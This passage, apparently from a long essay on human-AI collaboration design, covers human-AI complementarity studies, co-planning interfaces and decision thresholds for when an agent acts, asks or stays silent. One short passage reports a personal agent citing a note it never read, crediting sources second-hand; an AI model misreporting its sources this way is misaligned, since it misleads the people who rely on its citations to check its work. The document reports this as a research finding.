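The officer's resistance to wrong corrections no longer appears in the formula, because there are no wrong corrections. The highest possible score is 80, and the officer reaches it only by always deferring. Clearer explanations or more careful officers can't raise that maximum as long as the officer and the AI keep the answers they agree on.

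The officer and the system could easily make the same mistake if both rely on the same documents. When a charity's annual report misstates where the money went, both will rely on the false account. A phone call to the local council would help more than a redesigned screen, because it would give the officer information that the system lacks.

Most real cases lie between these two. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, measure the overlap as the correlation between the two parties' errors. Under their model, once the correlation passes a threshold, no rule for combining the parties' answers and confidence can beat the better party. Above that threshold, the two disagree mostly on cases where both are close to guessing. In their example, two radiologists are each right 75% of the time. Combining their answers probably can't help if shared training has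 raised the correlation to 0.8, but could help at 0.4.

The exact threshold depends on assumptions about how well confidence tracks accuracy. The result also does not cover discussions in which the two parties reach an answer neither started with. This matters for the shared screen because much of the work there happens before there are two answers to combine.

### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well the person alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. They expressed the 370 resulting effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, the pairs did 0.64 better than the person alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

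The loss came from decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options and the pair scored 0.27 below the better party. In tasks that involved creating content, such as text or images, the pair scored 0.19 above the better party. With only 34 effect sizes, that gain could be chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in, so the person and the AI have different work to do.

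It mattered even more who was better to begin with. When the person was the more accurate party, the pair beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. One set of experiments used the same interface and the same level of AI accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

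Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The formula gives a rough estimate of this second skill, assuming that errors were independent and that people kept the answers on which they and the AI agreed. By this estimate, the bird-watchers settled about 86% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. On hotel reviews, people settled about 60% correctly, compared with 69% if they had always trusted the AI.

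These averages may not apply well to a shared screen. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to an approval screen. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, and they showed a small gain that could well be due to chance. Results also varied enormously between experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments predate frontier language models and mostly used classifiers, which sort cases into categories.

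Newer experiments show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 420 papers, nearly all of them new, human-AI pairs beat the person alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pairs scored 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced that loss to 0.20.

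Pairs did better against both baselines when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This is encouraging for designers, but the experiments being compared differed in many other ways, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. Their checks on the agents' reading were also small.

Two clinical trials suggest that how people work with a system affects how much of its ability they can use. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. But the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

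*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial of a more collaborative design with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a synthesis showing where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, so the clinicians gained 7 to 10 points of a possible 15, while the physicians in the earlier trial gained 2 of a possible 16. This comparison is rough because the trials used different cases and scoring. Even with the better design, clinicians working with the AI didn't outscore the AI alone, though the difference was not statistically significant.

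Some human-AI pairs do better than either the person or the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly by themselves, and people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve, and that improvement can't have come from copying its answers. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and there would be fewer questions that a stronger one couldn't solve.

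### Pooling answers without a conversation

The largest gains in diagnosis came from groups whose members never spoke to each other. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) simulated groups of physicians, AI models or both, using more than 2,100 short written cases with known diagnoses. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports the main results, which cover over 40,000 diagnoses and five models.

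The all-AI groups outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians on average, but groups that mixed physicians and models were even more accurate. Adding a single model to a group of physicians helped substantially, and so did adding a physician to a group of models. The researchers attribute this to physicians and models making different types of errors, as a physician often knew the answer when the models failed.

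No member of these groups could talk another out of a correct answer, so the results don't depend on a physician's willingness to accept or resist advice. A foundation could copy the arrangement cheaply by having two officers and two models score each application separately, then combining the scores. This only works for questions the foundation has already agreed on. If the officers want to fund new groups and the models give established ones higher scores, averaging the scores will hide the disagreement without settling it.

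The study used written cases and covered diagnosis, not treatment. Patients rarely arrive with an organized written summary, and a real clinic might not have several physicians available for each patient.

### If the system is far ahead

Every gain described so far depends on the person sometimes being right when the system is wrong, and this happens less often as systems improve. The officer in the earlier example is right on 70 of 100 applicants and accepts nine in ten correct corrections. If the system is right on 80, the officer must reject 17% of its wrong corrections for the pair to be more accurate than the system alone. That share rises to 39% if the system is right on 90, and to 81% if it is right on 95. Above about 96, the pair is less accurate than the system alone even if the officer rejects every wrong correction.

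A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 suggests that some medical decisions are approaching this point. Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient, order tests and revise their hypotheses as results come in (KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

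With these numbers, and again assuming independent errors, the formula implies that a physician with the final say on the hard cases must accept more than 88% of the system's correct corrections for the pair to have any chance of outperforming the system alone. None of the seven clinical groups above accepted more than 81%. On the emergency cases the minimum is about 78%, and a physician with the spinal X-ray group's rates would have put the pair ahead by less than half a point.

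EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft compared its diagnostic system with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and that simulated cases can't establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital that will compare the system's assessments of patients with physicians' independent evaluations. If the researchers publish both sets of answers case by case, readers will be able to see how often a physician is right when the system is wrong, which the overall percentages don't show.

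The usual reasons for keeping people involved are local knowledge, values and responsibility, but these are good reasons to involve them in only some decisions.

Local knowledge matters most in what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken leg" cases. A formula may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema this evening, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. The grants officer who has heard that a charity's director has left is in the same position. Simulated cases offer little chance to use such knowledge, because the simulation contains everything either party can learn about the patient.

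But people also see exceptions where there are none, as the 238 wrong overrides in the knee study show. If the officer can add the news to the file, the agent can take it into account, so the officer needs a place to enter information but not necessarily a veto. Local knowledge is a reason to share the decision when nobody can tell in advance which facts will matter. For example, the officer may remember the director's departure only on seeing the charity's name next to a rival's.

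Values are a stronger reason to share a decision, because a system's accuracy can't be measured on questions such as whether a foundation should prefer poor districts to well-run charities. In medicine, even if a system makes the diagnosis, patients will differ over how much discomfort they would accept for a longer life. The argument is weaker for decisions that only apply a policy. Once the trustees have agreed on what counts as spending in the region, checking 100 sets of accounts against the rule involves few value judgments, and an officer who makes an exception for a favourite applicant is overriding the trustees.

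Responsibility is the weakest of the three reasons to put a person in every decision. Somebody should answer for the foundation's mistakes, but the director can do that by choosing the system, publishing its error rate and hearing appeals. A signature on each case adds little if the officer can't tell good answers from bad ones, and it recreates the double bind that Woods described. When a required sign-off makes decisions less accurate, it harms the applicants or patients.

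So the reply fails for decisions where someone can check the answer, the criteria are settled, the file contains the relevant information, and the system performs much better than the person. Eligibility checks could soon meet these conditions, if they don't already, and some diagnoses may too.

### Sorting the decisions

A designer can turn all this into a procedure.

1. Split the job into decisions small enough to have one answer each.
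2. For each decision, ask whether anyone could later show that the answer was wrong. If nobody could, because it depends on what people value, share it with whoever is entitled to make that choice. If very little depends on it, delegate it.
3. For the remaining decisions, have the person and the agent answer the same past cases separately, and count how often both are right, only one is, or neither is.
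4. If the person is almost never right when the agent is wrong, delegate the decision. Supervise it instead if a mistake would be serious or hard to undo and the person could recognise one.
5. If the person is often right when the agent is wrong, find out what they knew. If it can go in the file, add it and repeat the count. If it can't, share the decision.
6. Try the chosen arrangement and check that it does better than the agent alone.

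Asking the question in step 2 would have identified the analytical choices in the Anthropic trial as decisions to share. Every option was defensible, and the agent's preference usually prevailed. A designer who looked only at error rates would have delegated these choices.

Step 3 needs more cases than one might expect. In the eligibility example, only 14 of the 100 cases show whether the officer can resist a wrong correction. If the officer resisted 7 of those 14 corrections, the officer's true rate of resisting them could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters.

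The count should also reflect how much damage each error does. Suppose 18 of the system's 20 errors are minor, doing one unit of damage each, and the other two would send money to sham charities, doing 50 units each. An officer who catches both shams but wrongly overrides the system on five ordinary applicants lowers accuracy from 80% to 77%, but reduces the total damage from 118 units to 23. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where it may be worth including people who prevent rare disasters even if the AI is more accurate on average.

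For the grants officer, the result might look like this.

| Decision | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the applicant a registered charity? | Delegate | The public register settles it, and applicants can appeal |
| What were its income and reserves? | Delegate, with spot checks | The accounts contain the answer |
| Does the application look fraudulent? | Supervise | An accusation does harm, and the officer can check the evidence |
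| Should the award letters go out? | Supervise | The foundation can't easily take them back |
| How much should need count against finances? | Share | It depends on what the foundation values |
| Can this charity deliver the project? | Share | The officer may know things that no document mentions |
| Which of two close applications should win? | Share | Both values and local knowledge are involved |

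Most of the 60 applications would then need little of the officer's time, and the hour at the shared screen could go to the weights and a handful of close calls. A new model can eliminate the cases in which only the officer is right, and a new funding programme can create more, so the foundation should repeat the count whenever either changes.

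## Sharing the plan and the workspace

Once the foundation has decided that the officer and the agent should share a decision, a designer has to create the screen they will use to make it. The officer may need to see which document the agent relied on, and the agent may need a fact that only the officer has heard. The designer can work out most of these needs before drawing any controls.

### What each side needs from the other

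Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, described what software would have to do to take part in joint activity. They began with a "Basic Compact", the usually unspoken agreement among teammates to pursue the shared goal and keep their coordination from breaking down. It requires teammates to tell each other when they can't do their part. A grants agent that can't open a charity's accounts but scores the charity without saying so has broken the compact, even if the score is right.

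Many of the other challenges concern what the parties can see, foresee and change. An agent should make its status and intentions obvious, and notice those of its teammates. It should behave predictably, take direction and be able to negotiate goals. Planning software should involve people while the plan is still taking shape. Klein and colleagues also wanted every member of the team to help manage attention and limit the effort of coordinating, which affects when an agent should interrupt.

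These demands can conflict. Klein and colleagues warned that an agent becomes harder to predict when it adapts to its user. Suppose the grants agent infers from Monday's edits that the officer likes rural projects, and on Tuesday ranks rural applicants higher without telling the officer. The officer can't tell whether an application rose on its merits. If the agent instead adds "prefer rural projects" to the list of criteria, the officer can see the inference and delete it if it's wrong.

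### Interdependence analysis

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned demands like these into a method for designing teams of people and robots. The method starts from interdependence, meaning the ways each party needs or could use the other's help, and ends with three kinds of requirement. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status, knowledge and progress. Predictability means each can foresee the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence what the other does.

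The analysis goes roughly as follows.

1. Break the task into subtasks, and list the knowledge and abilities that each one requires.
2. Rate each party as the performer of each subtask: able to do it reliably, able to do it with some errors, able to contribute but in need of help, or unable to do it.
3. Rate the other party as a supporter: its help may be essential, may make the work more reliable or faster, or may be impossible.
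4. For each combination worth supporting, write down what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct.

Optional help is the easiest kind to overlook because the task appears to work without it. The agent can extract every charity's reserves by itself, so a designer might leave that subtask entirely to it. But an officer who knows the charities could notice that four million pounds is an implausible reserve for a village group, if the screen shows the figure while the officer is looking.

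For the grants round, part of the table might look like this.

| Subtask | Agent | Officer | Useful help | What the interface needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract income and reserves | Can do it, with some errors | Can do it, slowly | The officer spots implausible figures | Observable: each figure links to the page it came from |
| Set the weights | Can only suggest | Can do it | The agent works out the effects | Predictable: a preview of the new shortlist before the change takes effect |
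| Judge whether a charity can deliver | Can contribute | Can contribute | Each has facts the other lacks | Directable: the officer adds a fact and the agent rescores whatever depends on it |
| Spread awards across districts | Can do it, if told to | Can do it, but may forget | The officer sets the aim and the agent keeps count | Predictable: a warning before the list becomes lopsided |
| Phone the local council | Can't do it | Can do it | The agent drafts the questions | Observable to the agent: the call is pending, so the score stays provisional |

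In the last row, the agent needs to observe the officer. Otherwise, it may finish the ranking while the officer is still on the phone. Designers who think only about making the software transparent will probably miss requirements like this.

The ratings are guesses until someone tests them. Designers can estimate each performer's reliability from the same count of past cases they use to decide whether to share a decision. A new model may change half the ratings in the column. Johnson and colleagues used the method to design their entry for a 2013 contest in which teams controlled a simulated disaster robot, and they finished first of 26. That result is encouraging, but one winning entry can't show how much the analysis contributed.

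A display can also nominally meet an observability requirement and still mislead. *The Interface Is Downstream* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) describes a personal agent that cited a note on a book by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. The agent had never retrieved that note. It had read one of its own earlier summaries, which credited the note, but it did not cite the summary. A reviewer checked 33 of the agent's citations and classed 20 as second-hand in this way.

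One person both built and used this agent, so we can infer little about other systems from the rate. But a grants agent could easily do the same by citing a charity's accounts when it has read only its own notes on them. The link beside each figure should therefore lead to what the agent actually read.

### Plans that people can edit

Several recent systems try to meet these requirements through co-planning, in which a person and an agent write and revise the plan together, before and during the work. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan inside the document where a researcher already keeps notes. The researcher highlights a question, and the agent proposes several plans for answering it. The plan the researcher picks becomes a bulleted list in the document, and the researcher can edit, add or delete steps as in any other list.

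A switch beside each step assigns it to the researcher or the agent. The researcher can run the steps one at a time or all together, and the agent stops when it reaches a step that belongs to the researcher. The researcher can also edit finished steps. If the agent's search returns irrelevant papers, for example, the researcher can delete them and rerun the later steps on the corrected list. When an edit makes the rest of the plan pointless, Cocoa replaces the remaining steps with new ones. The design borrows from computational notebooks, documents in which data analysts write and run code in small blocks.

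In a lab study, 16 researchers worked on open questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chat window that ran the same agent, based on GPT-4o. They found Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3) and about as easy to use. With Cocoa, they spent 15% of the session working on the agent's outputs or on their own steps, and 34% inspecting output. With the chat window, they spent 3% asking for corrections and 54% inspecting output. But more control didn't lead to results they found more useful, at least in a session of about 25 minutes, and they rated usefulness at 3.5 with both systems. The chat window had no plan, so it's unclear how much of the difference between the systems came from Cocoa's editable plan rather than its other features.

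Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 15. Most participants gave every step to the agent, including the high-level ones that Cocoa had assigned to the user by default. Some were curious about what the agent could do, and one said there wasn't time to do any steps personally. Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more of the work for themselves, such as strategic decisions, close reading and stating the main idea. Seven volunteers are too few to establish a trend, but designers should be wary of using a one-hour test to decide how to divide steps between the user and the agent.

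Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI treats the user as a member of a team of agents. A lead agent writes a numbered plan in plain language and assigns each step to a web-browsing agent, a coding agent, a file-handling agent or the user (Mozannar, Bansal et al., *Magentic-UI*, 2025). A plan written as a computer program could be more flexible, but fewer people could read it.

The user can edit any step directly or ask for changes in the chat, and nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. After that, the user can pause the work, change upcoming steps, or take over the agent's web browser and hand it back. If the plan stops working, the lead agent drafts another and asks for approval again. Users couldn't change a completed step and continue from there, as they can in Cocoa, and four of the 12 people in a user study asked for this.

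Mozannar and colleagues first tested the system with simulated users on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, calculation and reading files. The system completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written guide to each task. It asked for help in only 10% of the tasks.

As many as 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained could come from tasks in which the simulated user supplied the final answer. It did so in 18% of the tasks, when the system produced no answer, and the guides often contained the answer. The large gain from very little help is therefore weaker evidence for co-planning than it first appears.

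The user study is more informative about plans. Each of the 12 participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants often edited the plans to add personal preferences. Several said the agent followed the plans faithfully, but three said it had not incorporated their changes. The agent also tended to stop collecting results after the first screenful. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent was taking the aquarium's prices from an unofficial website.

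### Plausible plans

That participant had seen the problem, but people more often approve a plan because it reads well. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent drafted a plan for each of six everyday tasks, then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six drafts were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent during execution, some could do both and some neither. Everyone reported whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and the researchers graded the plans from 1 to 5.

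The published scores let us work out how often the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans trusted them.

| Task | Quality of the draft | Trusted the draft | Quality after others edited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2 | 84% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 84% | 2.9 |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 94% | 2.7–2.9 |
| Alarm setting | 5 | 95% | 4.3–4.8 |
| Flight booking | 5 | 86% | 4.6–4.8 |
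| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 4.6–4.7 |

On average, people trusted about 87% of the flawed plans and about 87% of the good ones, so their trust was almost useless for predicting whether a plan would work.

People did check the plans. Of the 121 who could edit them, 104 changed at least one. They made one of the flawed plans slightly better and all three of the good ones worse. They also reported more mental effort and frustration than people who simply received the plan. Letting people edit a plan gives them control, but it doesn't help them tell which steps need changing.

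The currency task shows why this was hard. The request was to buy euros and then sell dollars. The draft put both trades into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it made one trade and skipped the other. Nobody who was unable to edit the draft got the right result, and only 10–13% of those who could edit it did. A tutorial had explained the rule, but the step made sense as English. The flaw was in how the agent would carry it out, so this was a failure of predictability. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step, which would have revealed that one trade was missing.

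Some errors become visible only once the work is under way. The plan for the trip to Japan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 22% of the people who could intervene during execution ended up with a correct trip, compared with about 5% of those who couldn't. The agent also went wrong in about a third of all runs that started from a top-quality plan. Across the six tasks, though, no arrangement was reliably more accurate than the others.

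GPT-3.5-turbo is very old, and a current agent is unlikely to forget the second trade. The pattern of trust may well persist with newer models, though, since people who trust every plan will be right more often as plans improve and will have less reason to look for the flawed ones.

One participant suggested a better routine of planning, testing, observing, and going back to planning. The grants officer could have the agent run its plan on five applications from last year before it processes the new ones. If a charity that did excellent work comes last, the officer knows something is wrong without having to find the mistake in the wording of step 4. A trial run can also expose choices that aren't in the plan.

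### Working at the same time

Cocoa and Magentic-UI both organise the work around a list of steps. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), the person and the agent share the work itself. Depending on the task, their shared workspace contains a text editor, a library of papers or a data notebook. Either side can change these at any time without waiting for a turn, but some things, such as the agent's search window, stay private. The software notifies both sides when a shared item changes or when nothing has happened for a while, and notifies the recipient when a message arrives.

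In the main study, 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, 50 for each of three tasks. The researchers compared the joint results with what a fully autonomous agent produced from the opening request alone. The joint results won 86% of the time for travel plans, 74% for data analyses and 66% for the "related work" sections of academic papers (95% confidence interval 53% to 79%).

The autonomous agent had no way to learn what the user wanted, which probably explains much of the difference. This is a fair argument for having agents talk to users. But nobody did the tasks without an agent, so we can't tell from the study whether the pairs achieved complementary performance.

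Between 21% and 32% of users' moves were direct actions in the workspace, and the rest were messages or waiting. Users were least satisfied with the related-work task, at 3.06 out of 5. Many knew the field, had firm views on how to organise the papers, and ended up dictating the work step by step.

Shao and colleagues also read through all 150 sessions and classified what went wrong. A session could have several types of failure.

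| Type of failure | Sessions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 65% | The agent works on without reporting progress |
| Situational awareness | 40% | It asks again about something the user has already answered |
| Planning | 39% | It fails to revise a plan when circumstances change |
| Awareness of the environment | 28% | It overlooks a limit of its tools |
| Personalisation | 16% | It doesn't adapt to preferences the user has shown |

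In the two most common types, the agent fails to meet Klein's basic demands that it make its own status obvious and keep track of its teammates. Stronger models may fail in these ways less often, but an interface can also help. For example, a progress line can show the agent's status even when the agent doesn't write a message.

Removing turns seems to help. When professional travel planners and data analysts compared the system with a version that made the person and the AI take turns, 70% preferred working without turns. Each task had only 20 participants, so neither result would be convincing by itself, but the travel planners also gave the version without turns significantly higher satisfaction scores.

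If people can edit at any moment, the agent has to work out what each edit means. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in an agent that draws web pages in the design program Figma, one visible operation at a time. The ten professional designers who tried it liked watching the work take shape and wanted to join in. But the agent couldn't tell their changes from its own and sometimes undid them, so designers who had this problem stopped intervening.

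The researchers then built a second agent, Cleo, which tracks who changed what. It revises its plan only if the designer's changes conflict with the plan or point in a new direction. Twelve designers used Cleo for two tasks each, and the researchers analysed 255 turns (a turn is everything the agent does in response to one request). They also played recordings back to the designers and asked them to explain their actions.

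| What the designer did | Share of turns | When designers tended to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Watched | 70% | They didn't yet know what the agent could do, or had nothing more pressing to do |
| Handed off and did something else | 69% | They knew what the agent could do, and their own work mattered more |
| Joined in on the canvas | 34% | They had no other work, and showing was easier than explaining |
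| Gave new instructions | 27% | Explaining was easier, and they had work of their own to return to |
| Stopped the agent | 7% | They thought it couldn't do the task, or didn't know how to correct it |

The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these things in one turn. They might hand off a task, check on it a minute later and then join in. An interface that makes people choose "autonomous" or "collaborative" mode at the start would not suit this behaviour well.

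Designers sometimes joined in for reasons other than fixing mistakes. Some completed a part that the agent hadn't reached yet. Others copied a half-finished layout and developed it separately, or changed one element to show the agent what they wanted elsewhere. These observations cover 12 people in one profession, with no comparison group, so the percentages may not apply to other work.

Edits will be ambiguous here too. If the grants officer raises one charity's score from 6 to 8, the agent has to determine whether the officer is correcting only that score or demonstrating a rule. The screen could offer both interpretations beside the new score: "this charity only" and "the seven others with the same problem".

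### Is a text terminal enough?

Some of the most popular agents run in a terminal, a window where the user and the computer exchange lines of text, with no canvas or special plan editor. A programmer types a request, the agent prints a plan or a proposed change, and the programmer accepts it, refuses it or types a correction. *Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026) argues that these agents succeed because the terminal has three properties that take effort to build into other interfaces.

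A terminal has three properties that help people and AI agents work together. It uses text, which language models read and write, so the agent doesn't have to interpret screenshots or work out where to click. It makes the work transparent by showing the requests, the agent's explanations, its actions and the user's approvals in one readable stream. People can also now use it without memorising commands, because they can write in ordinary language. These properties come quite close to what Johnson and colleagues require. The stream makes the work observable, a printed plan makes it more predictable, and the user can direct it by typing a correction.

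The argument is persuasive for programming but weaker as a general claim. Programmers used terminals long before agents existed, so the popularity of terminals among them isn't evidence that terminals suit everyone. De Masi ran no experiments and says that spatial and visual tasks need more than text. The paper also cites a success rate of about 12% for agents that operate graphical screens, but that figure is from 2024, and such agents have improved greatly since.

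A stream of text is also a poor place to keep a plan, because the plan scrolls out of sight as the agent works. Comparing 60 applications would mean scrolling back and forth through hundreds of lines. De Masi considers clear turn-taking an advantage, but most of the professionals in the Collaborative Gym comparison preferred to work without it.

Readable text doesn't guarantee a shared decision, either. The analysts in Anthropic's coin-flip trial used Claude Code, one of De Masi's main examples, and still mostly chose whatever the agent favoured.

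Anthropic analysed Claude Code sessions by having a model attribute each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to build, but only about 20% of those about how to build it. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction for users whom the model rated as experts in the task, compared with 5 for novices.

The classifier used only the transcripts, so it may have missed choices the agent made without mentioning them. Even so, designers can use the split to see where a plan needs more detail. If the officer decides to favour small charities, that step in the shared plan should expand to show how the agent will define "small", at least where a different definition would change the shortlist.

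### Several people and one agent

A foundation usually has more than one officer, as well as a finance director and a board of trustees. An edit to the plan is an instruction when only one person works with the agent, but it may be one side of an argument when several people do.

*We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes what can happen when colleagues each use AI separately. Twelve researchers in three teams of four had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper. All three teams said the AI tools produced more than they had time to take in together, and one participant wrote that AI "is a multiplier for personal work, not team work." One team decided not to use AI to design its experiment. Another received an AI-drafted summary of a teammate's hypotheses, full of acronyms the others couldn't follow.

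Observers logged 33 interactions with AI but recorded what the team did with the output in only six. People may have decided privately, or the observers may have been too busy to keep up. The deadline was extreme and every team had AI, so the session can't show how much of the trouble came from the tools.

Sankaran and Banerjee propose connecting people's AI sessions so that a team can inspect the assumptions, evidence and decisions behind each result. They haven't tested the proposal, and pooling people's input may not be enough. They describe a field experiment by Farach and colleagues with 388 employees of the retailer Gap, in which some pairs talked a task through and then had Microsoft's Copilot draft a document from the transcript. Scores were about five points lower on a 22-point scale under this procedure, but differences in timing, dropout and grading make the cause unclear.

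Cocoa's editor lets several people type in one document, but its studies involved one researcher at a time. Until someone studies shared agents, interdependence analysis is a reasonable starting point. The designer can give each person a column and ask the same questions about observing, predicting and directing. This raises at least three issues for the grants round that a single officer never faces.

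If the trustees have authority over the weights, an officer's change should appear as a proposal until the trustees approve it. The agent shouldn't follow the latest edit automatically, because the ranking would then depend on who edited last.

People sharing a workspace may also disagree. If one officer scores a charity 9 for local need and another scores it 3, an agent that records only the average, 6, hides their disagreement, which is the most useful fact about the application. The agent should show both scores, with the officers' names and reasons, to whoever has to resolve the disagreement.

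The third is confidentiality, which complicates common ground. An officer may tell the agent in confidence that a charity's director has left. If the agent then lowers the charity's rank on the shared screen, the other officers will see a change they can't explain, but giving the reason would break the confidence. Before using the information in a shared ranking, the agent should ask the officer who else may see it.

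## Deciding when the system should act, ask or stay silent

An agent that shares a workspace with the grants officer can speak up or change something at any time. If it excludes an application without asking, it may remove a charity the officer wanted to fund. If it asks about every doubt, the officer may as well read the files. If it stays silent about a problem, the officer may never hear about it.

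Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, treated the choice between acting, asking and staying silent as a calculation. Interface researchers were then divided between improving the tools that people operate directly and building agents that act for them. Horvitz wanted both in one interface and tried out the idea in a calendar assistant called LookOut.

### A calendar assistant that could hold back

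LookOut ran alongside Microsoft's email program, Outlook. When the user opened a message, a classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something because of it. The classifier had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing, though the user could still start it by clicking an icon. If the probability was moderate, it asked whether the user wanted an appointment. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

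If a message didn't imply a specific day and time, LookOut showed a suitable week instead of guessing. It also waited before offering anything. Horvitz had timed how long people looked at a message before they turned to the calendar, and found that the pause grew with message length and then levelled off. Questions disappeared after a while if the user ignored them.

Horvitz's twelve principles generalise from details like these. Five concern the decision itself. The system should offer automation worth having, allow for uncertainty about what the person wants, consider where their attention is, weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting, and ask when the uncertainty matters. Four limit the damage from a wrong guess. The person should be able to start or stop the service easily and refine the result, mistakes should do little harm, and the system should attempt less when it is less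 certain. The other three are to behave politely, remember recent exchanges and keep learning from the user.

### From a probability to a decision

Let *p* be the probability that the person wants a certain action. The system can act or wait, and the person may or may not want the action, so there are four outcomes, each with a utility (a number for how good it is for the person). The expected values are:

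- acting: *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)
- waiting: *p* × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(wait, unwanted)

Only the differences matter. Let *B* be the benefit of a wanted action, u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted), and let *L* be the loss from an unwanted one, u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Acting is better than waiting when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means when *p* is above

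*p*\* = *L* / (*B* + *L*).

As a third option, the system can ask a question that reveals whether the person wants the action, and then act only if they do. The question places a burden *c* on the person. If staying silent has a value of 0, acting is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* and asking is worth *pB* − *c*. Asking is better than staying silent when *p* > *c*/*B*, and better than acting when *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

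Horvitz assigned two utilities to asking, one for when the person wants the action and one for when they don't. The version here is a special case that assumes the person answers correctly.

### Excluding an application

Suppose the grants agent finds signs that a charity spends too little in the foundation's region and could exclude the charity's application. An exclusion the officer wants is worth 10 because it saves some reading. An unwanted one is worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0 because the application stays in the pile, and asking a question subtracts 2.

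| Probability that the officer wants the exclusion | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **0** | −1 | −17 |
| 0.50 | 0 | **3** | −5 |
| 0.70 | 0 | **5** | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 7.5 | **8.5** |

The agent should stay silent when the probability is below 0.2 (2/10), ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.9, and exclude the application without asking when it is above 0.9 (1 − 2/20). If the agent couldn't ask, it would exclude the application at a probability of 2/3 or higher.

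A question adds the most value when *p* is 2/3, where acting and staying silent are equally good. The agent is most uncertain at 0.5, but it already has a fairly good reason to leave the application alone at that point.

The thresholds move with the circumstances.

| Situation | What changes | Silent below | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| The officer can restore the application | An unwanted exclusion costs 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
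| The officer is busy | A question costs 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The officer is about to leave for a meeting | A question costs 7 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The question can wait for a break | A question costs 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

An undo button helps only if the officer notices the mistake. If the officer spots half of the unwanted exclusions, with a loss of 4 each, and misses the other half, with a loss of 20 each, the average loss is 12. The agent should then act alone only when the probability that the officer wants the exclusion is above 0.83.

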